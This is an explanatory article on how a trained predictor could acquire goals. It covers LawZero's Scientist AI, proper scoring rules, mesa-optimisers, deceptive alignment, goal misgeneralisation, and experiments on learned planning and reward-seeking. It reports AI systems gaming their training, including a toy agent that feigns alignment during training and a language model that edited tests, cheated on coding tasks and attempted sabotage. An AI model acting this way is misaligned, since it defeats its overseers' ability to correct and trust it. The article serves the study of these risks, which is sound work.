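# Goal drift in training: how a system trained to predict could acquire goals, and how training might prevent it

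## How an estimator is trained, and what it would mean for it to have a goal

Goal drift in training occurs when a machine-learning system acquires, during training, a goal that its training objective does not contain. A system has a goal in this sense if it tends to choose outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. Goal drift is most directly relevant to the work of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build very capable AI that predicts and explains but has no aims of its own. Its proposal centers on an estimator, a trained system that takes a question and returns a probability. An estimator starts as a random network and is meant to become an accurate model of the world. Neither has goals, but the worry is that the estimator might acquire some during training.

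Researchers also use "goal drift" for a different problem, in which a language-model agent departs from its instructions during a long task. Such an agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, often with tools. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and found that every agent they evaluated drifted more when the setting required adaptation over a long period and pushed against the original goal. Newer agents drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which recent agents were told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. They mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but often drifted when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. The agents in these experiments are given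 a goal and their networks stay fixed, whereas an estimator in training starts without a goal and its network is still changing, so the results are weak evidence about estimators.

### Training and scoring

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a simple example of an estimator, which takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. More generally, an estimator takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Language models also produce probabilities, but for which piece of text comes next. A language model can give "flat" a high probability after "the Earth is" because many people wrote that in its training text, regardless of whether it is true.

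An estimator is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers first set the parameters at random, so the network's first answers are noise. The network then computes probabilities for a batch of statements, and a formula called the loss turns the errors into a single number, which is larger for worse answers. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and the training program moves every parameter slightly in that direction. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. No step checks how the network arrives at its answers, so training keeps any method that lowers the loss.

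So a great deal hangs on the formula. Take an event whose true probability is 0.7, and let the estimator return p. Under squared error the cost is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, which on average comes to

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

Returning 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for returning 0.9 and 0.30 for returning 1. No forecast can get below 0.21, because the event itself is uncertain. The slope of the average loss is 2(p − 0.7), where p is the answer returned, so gradient descent pushes the answer down at 0.9 and up equally hard at 0.5. The push disappears only at 0.7.

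Some reasonable-looking formulas reward false certainty. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the average penalty for forecasting p on an event with a 70% chance would be 0.7 − 0.4p. The accurate forecast of 0.7 would then have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would have only 0.30, so training would push the estimator to round every probability to 0 or 1.

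A loss that avoids this is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier introduced the squared-error score in 1950 so that forecasters could not improve their scores by reporting dishonestly. Write S(P, R) for the average penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution R. The rule is proper if S(R, R) ≤ S(P, R) for every P and R, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = R. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is −log of the probability given to the outcome that happened, is also strictly proper. With natural logarithms, the average penalty for the event above is 0.61 for an answer of 0.7 and 0.76 for an answer of 0.9. Minimising this score is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a statistical model.

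Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that such rules encourage a forecaster to be honest. That makes sense for a person, who has a belief and might misreport it. An untrained network has no belief yet, and the rule only ensures that its average loss is lowest at the true probabilities. The rule determines little about how forecasts with higher loss compare. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and an estimator in training is always imperfect. The result that loss is lowest at the true probabilities also assumes that the forecast does not affect the odds of the event.

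### The intended target

Most questions worth asking an estimator have no known frequency to match. For these, LawZero's target is the Bayesian posterior. A prior, P₀, assigns probabilities before any data are seen, and conditioning it on the dataset Dₙ gives the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), describes the posterior as a weighting of theories. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data if the theory were true. The proposal's prior favours shorter theories, halving a theory's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down.

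In a toy example, a coin is fair under one theory and lands heads nine times in ten under another. The second theory takes three more bits to state, so it starts with an eighth of the weight of the first. The coin then lands heads five times in a row. The probability of this is about 0.03 under the fair theory and 0.59 under the biased one. Multiplying these by the starting weights and normalizing gives the fair theory about 30% of the posterior and the biased theory about 70%. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the weighted average of the two forecasts: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

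Ordinary maximum-likelihood training, given the same choice of theories, would pick the one that fits best and answer 0.9. Bengio and colleagues regard relying on a single theory as a safety problem, because an action may be harmful under the theory that was left out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal version of the plan, therefore requires a loss J that is zero at the posterior and positive for every other estimator. The paper calls the posterior honest because the prior, the data and the range of theories determine its answers. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is bad.

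A network can only approximate the exact posterior, because computing it would mean summing over an astronomical number of theories. The 2025 proposal points to existing methods that would produce the exact posterior if training reached the minimum, but it acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with short theories and networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

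### Prediction and action

The plan rests on a distinction between predicting what agents will do, or what an action will cause, and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. A predictor's answer depends only on the evidence, whereas an agent's also depends on what the answer will bring about. An estimator could accurately predict whether a certain lie would fool a certain bank without telling any lies. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, compared this to a weather model, which forecasts the weather without caring what it is.

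LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, surrounds the estimator with other parts. Engineers first rewrite the training data to separate "source S said X" from "X is true", a step called contextualisation. The estimator (the "Predictor" in the formal paper) learns from the rewritten data. A generator (the "Explainer") proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and the estimator judges how probable they are. The estimator also serves as a guardrail. Before an answer goes out, it predicts how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of some named harm, compared with staying silent, and the system withholds the answer if the rise is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55%, then puts the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system withholds the prediction. In this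 design, the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator checks its output. Only other copies of the estimator and the people who read its explanations check the estimator itself, and if it had a stake in the outcome, it would undermine the guardrail and the rest of the system.

### What agency consists of

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical account, divides agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. More exactly, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by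 favouring one outcome when nothing in the situation does. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of the three substantially reduces the danger. They aim to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

An estimator has few affordances, or ways to act on the world. It only returns a number, but people act on that number, and Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that even a question-answering machine can affect the world through its users. An estimator's safety therefore depends mostly on whether it is goal-directed.

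A chess engine prefers winning to losing. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast two classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. In their view, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no preference, because that loss follows naturally from making observations, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does have a preference. For example, if errors on rainy days count twice and the true probability of rain is q, the answer with the lowest average loss is 2q/(1 + q), so a 70% chance of rain comes out as 82%.

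The example shows how changing the loss can slant a previously unslanted network, but it is a poor example of a goal. The slanted classifier always overstates the chance of rain, regardless of the forecast's consequences. If a system had a goal in the sense that matters for safety, its outputs would depend on their consequences. LawZero comes close to this in a footnote, where it says that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. Taken literally, that covers too much, because an honest forecast of a bank run should account for the panic the forecast might start. The outputs must also lean towards a favoured outcome, in ways that make them less accurate or in cases where accuracy leaves the choice open.

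### Recognising a goal from behaviour

Bengio and colleagues propose a statistical sign of intention: the system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. In an estimator, this would appear as errors that together favour one outcome. Suppose engineers ask it twenty safety questions about a new chemical plant, and every answer understates the danger by just enough for the plant to go ahead. If each error were independently as likely to be high as low, the chance of twenty low ones in a row would be about one in a million. But a single mistaken belief about one type of valve could also produce all twenty errors without any goal. To distinguish these explanations, the engineers could ask the same questions in a setting where the answers don't affect whether the plant goes ahead. A mistake about valves would persist there, so errors that disappeared would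 point to a goal. Persistent errors would not rule one out, since the network might not detect that the setting had changed.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a more formal test. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a thing has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one helps to predict what it does, and turns this into a quantity that one can compute in simple models of decision-making. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no such measure is objective, because the score reflects only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. The objection seems right, and in practice it means that a tester must decide in advance which outcomes to look for. It matters less for safety, because twenty coordinated underestimates of danger would be dangerous however one described the system that made them.

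An estimator with no memory of earlier questions might still have a goal, because its parameters persist from one question to the next and a leaning stored there would be present every time. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that pursuing a goal takes a persistent state to keep track of it, and their design starts afresh with each question. This does block plans that need a record of earlier questions.

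### The path between start and target

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network is very unlikely to have a goal at the start of training, because its parameters are random and holding a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, each fitted to circumstances. The target of training is an idealised scientist who cares only about understanding the world. The difficulty is to ensure that the optimisation in between "does not happen to acquire new goals along the way". They add that this matters most when people use the estimator's predictions, because the predictions then have effects. Their main answer is to keep every signal about those effects out of training, a property they call consequence invariance.

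The claim about the start of training is the most secure of these, but it holds only if the network starts with random weights. The 2025 proposal describes LawZero's short-term plan as adapting an existing language model into a guardrail, and such a model has already learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. The formal paper rules out starting from an existing language model in the full design but allows it in experiments.

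The claim about the target has a different weakness, because any estimator used in practice will have a loss somewhat above the minimum, where a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee what kind of estimator it is. Two networks can have the same loss even if one makes scattered errors and the other makes errors that serve a goal. A goal also need not arise by accident, because gradient descent would strengthen one that helped the network predict. This could happen through a learned optimiser, a trained network that itself searches among options for those that score well on some internal criterion, which may not match the loss.

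## Inner misalignment: when a trained system's goal differs from its training target

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the theory of learned optimisers, or "mesa-optimizers", which are trained networks that themselves search among options. By the paper's definition, a system is an optimiser if it runs a search guided by an objective represented inside it, regardless of its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap, because training optimises them for low error but they don't optimise anything themselves.

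When training does produce an optimiser, two optimisers are involved. Gradient descent, the "base optimizer", searches through parameter settings for one that does well on the base objective, which for an estimator is the loss. The trained network searches through possible outputs for one that does well on its own learned objective (the "mesa-objective"). Engineers write the base objective, but the learned objective is whatever criterion gradient descent found that led to good outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the learned objective to the base objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to match the base objective to what the engineers want.

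Their main analogy is biological evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness. Plants mostly follow fixed responses, but human brains search among plans and judge them by things like food and company. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

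### Proxy alignment and deceptive alignment

Suppose engineers train an agent to find doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the door-seeking agent still finds the doors, while the red-seeking agent navigates just as skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the red-seeking agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the base objective only in the situations that training covered.

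Redness here is a proxy, something that was correlated with the base objective during training, and this kind of mismatch is called proxy alignment. A robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible cleans them as a side effect, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that aims to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner cleans floors as a means to that end, until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Pseudo-alignment can also depend on a mistaken belief. A robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence would clean well while it believed that cleaning destroys dirt, but would clean less well once it learned that cleaning only moves the dirt elsewhere.

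In deceptive alignment, a learned optimiser scores well on the base objective to keep training from changing its own, different objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The learned objective must extend past the next parameter update, since otherwise the optimiser has no reason to protect it. The optimiser must have some model of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training stops or because it can interfere with training.

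They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid that runs for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training replaces its objective with reaching A. Going to B immediately gives one visit, while going to A twice and then to B gives three. Training can't correct a robot that follows the second plan, because it behaves perfectly in training. Even a robot that couldn't tell which episode it was in would do best by choosing at random, heading for B somewhat more than half the time.

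### Training selects for behaviour

The argument that training could produce such systems has three premises: that training selects networks for their behaviour, not their motives, that search is a compact way to behave well on varied tasks, and that several internal goals fit the same training behaviour. If all three hold, training may produce a network that searches, and the goal guiding its search may differ from the training target.

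Hubinger and colleagues express the point about motives in two lines. Write π_θ for the behaviour of a network with parameters θ. Training looks for

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)],

and if the network is an ideal optimiser, its behaviour is

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The learned objective, O_mesa, doesn't appear in the first line, so it can affect training only through the behaviour it leads to.

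Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects that describing training as selection leaves out how it works. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner describes reward as shaping computations step by step. If an agent gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The goal that forms therefore depends on what the network was already computing. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, so selection doesn't specifically favour reward as the goal.

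This objection helps to predict which goals are likely, but it doesn't refute the premise, since no step of training compares the network's goal with the loss. Turner disputes that a mismatch is bad. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a later essay by Turner, compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. This is a fair point about a cleaning robot, whose owners would be happy for it to value clean rooms over high scores. It is less reassuring for an estimator, because its engineers don't want it to have any preferences about outcomes.

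### Search as a compact method

Strong chess programs search through possible moves because there are too many positions to store a good move for each. Even for a single problem, a search program can be shorter than a stored solution. A list of every turn in one very long maze takes more space than a general path-finding program, so a training process that favours short programs might produce one that solves all mazes after training on only one.

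Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when search pays. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits for N tasks that each need a different approach. Building a network that does x bits of searching on every task uses up f(x) of those bits, and the remainder goes into tuning, which has to be spread over all the tasks. Each task then gets a total of

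(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With 5 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 200 bits, and adding one bit of search would remove 2 bits of tuning from each. With 100 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 10 bits, and adding one bit of search would remove 0.1 bits from each. Search is the better use of bits when there are more than 10 tasks.

The same paper contains most of the objections. Simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it, which favours doing the optimisation during training and leaving the network with rules of thumb. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the score, so it may never build a search procedure if half of one is no use. These objections make search less likely in some systems but don't rule it out in large networks with varied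 tasks. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a December 2023 dialogue with the researcher Oliver Sourbut, even Turner agreed that language models do some planning internally, without writing it down.

The step from search to goals is weaker. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. A network could search for a good chess move when shown a chessboard and for a short route when shown a map, without pursuing any one goal in both cases.

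### Several goals fit the same training

Adding a few blue doors to the maze would separate the door-seeking agent from the red-seeking one. But sometimes training can't separate two goals even when the data show which one is rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent whose reward depends on the lamp. The reward arrives after the delay, so the data show that it comes from the lamp. But training scores only behaviour, and an agent that maximises button presses would behave the same as one that maximises light, since both would press the button as often as possible.

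Proxies also tend to be easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) add in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a proxy may give more frequent feedback than the intended goal, or depend on features that a network learns more easily.

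More varied training reduced the problem in video-game experiments, but engineers have to think of the relevant variation in advance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war. Also, if networks more easily find objectives with shorter descriptions, each extra bit in the description of the base objective roughly doubles the number of easier objectives that training has to rule out. Nor would varied training expose a deceptively aligned system that could tell what each test required.

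The argument supports only the conclusion that the wrong goal may emerge, and does not establish how likely that is. Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

### Related failures

Inner misalignment is easy to confuse with a badly specified objective. If engineers wanted an agent to reach doors but rewarded it for reaching anything red, an agent that sought red things would be doing what they trained it to do. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, and they note that a system trained on a flawed goal can also generalise badly from it.

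An agent that meets blue doors might also just bump into walls, which would be an ordinary error rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

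They call the second result goal misgeneralisation. They define it as occurring when a system in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require internal search or any representation of a goal. In one example, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown quantities for it to ask about. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but such a fit is much weaker evidence of a goal than choosing outputs because of their outcomes would be.

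Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares two explanations of a path τ that the system takes through its environment. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some unknown reward R and averages over the possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other, p_dev(τ), averages in the same way over fixed rules for responding to inputs. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. This still tests behaviour only.

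Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned learned optimiser as a special case of goal misgeneralisation, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the two as separate routes to a wrong goal, partly because a learned optimiser might conceal its objective. Either way, pursuing a wrong goal differs from ordinary error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that giving an agent a better model of the world should reduce ordinary errors but can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

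### What it would take to rule the problem out

Much of the debate consists of attempts to show that a premise fails for a certain kind of system. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that these attempts miss the main problem, which is that nobody has a strong argument that misaligned optimisers won't arise, even in cases where one might expect to find such an argument. In his view, the evolutionary analogy and the story about deception only illustrate how these optimisers could arise, so refuting them wouldn't show that training is safe.

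In Demski's version of the worry, a rich space of possible networks contains some harmful learned optimisers, and some of these score very well. A powerful search through that space keeps only the networks that score very well, so training has some chance of finding a harmful optimiser. The argument doesn't depend on rewards or survival, and Demski rejects the view that networks trained only to predict, such as GPT, are exempt.

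A preference for simple networks may not exclude a harmful optimiser, even though the optimiser needs a goal and a way to plan in addition to the world model that an honest predictor needs. Demski argues that if the world contains people who plan, an accurate predictor already has to describe goals and planning, so the optimiser may add little complexity. A preference for fast networks doesn't clearly help either. People think with a roughly constant amount of processing per moment, so a time limit that allowed useful work would also allow humanlike thought. A system could also spread a harmful computation thinly over a long period of use.

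Demski is right about the burden of proof, at least for a project like LawZero's, which aims at safety by design. But the four steps establish only "a chance", and they would establish a chance of almost any unwanted property. For example, some networks predict accurately until a certain date and then produce nonsense, and nobody worries much about those. How seriously to take the argument depends on how common harmful optimisers are among high-scoring networks and how easily gradient descent reaches them.

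John Wentworth, commenting on the *Prospectus*, questions whether many of these cases are inner misalignment at all. Wentworth thinks an objective has no definite meaning apart from the data and the prior, so bad training data are as much a specification failure as a bad formula. On this view, inner alignment covers only cases where training falls short of its optimum and a harmful system exploits the shortfall. Demski replies that a problem can be both a specification failure and an inner alignment failure. Wentworth's distinction is useful for an estimator because a better optimiser would help with a goal that survives only above the minimum loss, but not with a fault in the minimum itself.

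### The charge of an agent inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a learned optimiser is the network itself running a search, not a separate agent that emerges within it. They were anticipating the common criticism that the theory imagines a little person inside the machine. In the dialogue with Sourbut, Turner makes a more specific objection, to the idea that a network uses its planning machinery "consistently for some covert goal which is roughly stable across situations". Turner accepts that GPT-4 could plan and, in the right setting, deceive. But when someone asked it for a poem, it presumably just wrote the poem, without considering how the poem might serve a hidden plan.

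The usual argument that training would produce a single stable goal is that one goal is simpler than many separate routines and training favours simplicity. Turner considers this extremely weak evidence and gives the evolutionary analogy almost no weight. The best argument Turner can find is that people learn within their lifetimes by broadly similar methods and end up with some lasting goals, which raises the probability to no more than a few percent. A hypothesis needs more support than fitting the observations, since the hypothesis that all models will behave normally until 2025 and then talk only about Shrek fits them too.

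Sourbut replies that a network that predicts people would benefit from using the same planning machinery across contexts. This machinery would be more like a template, with each context supplying the goal, than an agent with its own goals, but later training might fix one goal in place and make it persist. Sourbut also thinks that being as consistent as a human would probably be enough to make a system dangerous. The two agree that a language model embedded in software that makes it pursue long-term goals can deceive people, but they leave open when training alone would produce goals that hold across contexts.

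Turner's criticism is strongest against deceptive alignment, which requires an objective that extends across parameter updates. It is weaker against proxy alignment, because a red-seeking agent needs its objective only while it is in a maze.

### A system that only outputs probabilities

An estimator's loss depends only on the probabilities it returns and on what turned out to be true, so the premise that training selects for behaviour applies to it fully. There also seems to be a strong case that it would learn to search, because it has to answer questions about almost everything. But if it searched for the explanations that best fit the evidence, it would be a learned optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition and still have no preference about what happens in the world. It would become dangerous if it searched through its possible answers and scored them by the effects of giving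 them.

The premise that several goals fit the same training is harder to apply to an estimator than to an agent. An agent rewarded for reaching a door could have gone there for many reasons. Under a proper scoring rule, each question has one best probability, so an estimator with a goal must answer almost exactly like a disinterested one wherever training tests it. Some ambiguity remains. If experts supply the training answers, "what is true" and "what experts would accept" agree on all of them, and the estimator might learn to predict the experts. That would be a serious error, but it would not give the estimator a stake in outcomes.

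An estimator could keep a stake in outcomes through training if that stake affected only answers that training never checks, or if the estimator answered accurately for now in order to have influence later. The second possibility is called deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends beyond the current question, and accurate prediction does not obviously require such an objective. In remarks quoted in the discussion below the dialogue, Evan Hubinger said the biggest reason to expect that training on prediction alone won't lead to deception is that the task "just predict the world" is simple, but he called this a guess. The task is less simple when the world includes people who plan, because an estimator that models how they search for good actions already has much of what it would need to search among its own answers.

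## What experiments show about goals acquired in training

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for the kind of search that the theory predicts, and have found planning in a chess network, a puzzle-solving agent and a language model. Other experiments test whether training gives systems goals that nobody specified. Most of the systems in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. An estimator would instead learn from the errors in its predictions, so how much we can learn about estimators from each experiment depends partly on how its system was trained.

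### Planning inside trained networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network learned to predict moves, and it takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The full engine also uses a separate program to search through possible moves, but the researchers left it out. Even without it, the network has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, each with only one winning first move.

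The researchers then made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the values it computed for one square into its run on the original board. Replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square changed on the board and the square of the first move, the next most influential square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. The second move's square should have little special importance if the network judged only the current position.

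The network also has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting to zero the single weight that controls the flow from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier given the network's internal values identified the follow-up move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when given the values from a copy of the network with random parameters.

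These results show look-ahead along one line of play, in hard puzzles chosen because they were likely to require it. Search also involves comparing several lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned priors, its leanings towards certain moves, can override its look-ahead, so a network's planning procedure may not always determine what it does.

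The version of Leela in these puzzles learned from records of an earlier model's search, and its loss measured how closely it matched them. A predictive loss can therefore produce look-ahead, at least when the target is the output of a search. This supports the concern that an estimator might learn to plan by modelling people who plan. It is not evidence that the network has preferences about outcomes. Its top-rated moves make for strong chess, but the aim of winning came from the engine it learned to imitate, and its answers during training had no effect on the recorded games.

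In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned to solve Sokoban puzzles from reward over 250 million steps. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around an 8 × 8 grid onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers had not given it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

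The researchers guessed that a planning agent would record, for each square, whether it would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. They trained very simple classifiers to read these predictions from the agent's internal state, and these did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

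The researchers tested whether the plans controlled the agent's behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's internal state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Making the agent push a box the long way round was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%.

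This agent predicts the results of its moves and acts on those predictions, so it is closer to having a goal than the chess network is. But it pursues the goal its designers rewarded. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second network design and a second game, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it represented words that could end the line. When the researchers suppressed the most likely word, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Anthropic had trained the model first to predict text and then to be a helpful assistant, so the experiment does not show which stage produced the planning.

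### Goals that nobody specified

The best-known early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end of the level. The mistake became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that fairly limited variation could prevent the mistake. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

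CoinRun shows that a capable system can learn the wrong thing from a correct reward, but the agent may not have had a goal in the stricter sense of choosing outputs because of their outcomes. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. A more systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features drive how an agent's behaviour carries over to new environments. This fits CoinRun, where the end of the level is a conspicuous landmark.

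More recent work concerns reward hacking in language models, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For example, it might edit the tests meant to check its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. The researchers had taught it about possible cheats beforehand, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would have this result.

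Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model comes to treat the approval of its grader, the process that scores its outputs, as a target separate from doing the task properly. They say inoculation prompting is a partial remedy because it narrows the gap between what the developers seem to want and what training rewards, but it can still leave unwanted behaviour.

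### Seeking the grader's approval

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure reward-seeking, their term for how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

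The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither produced better code.

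The test needed an opposing party because an earlier version, with documents about only one party, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. When the two parties conflict, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so because it assumes they agree.

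Let R be the share of a copy's outputs that have some feature f. Write G_f for documents in which the grader prefers f and D_¬f for documents in which the other party prefers its opposite. The measure is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

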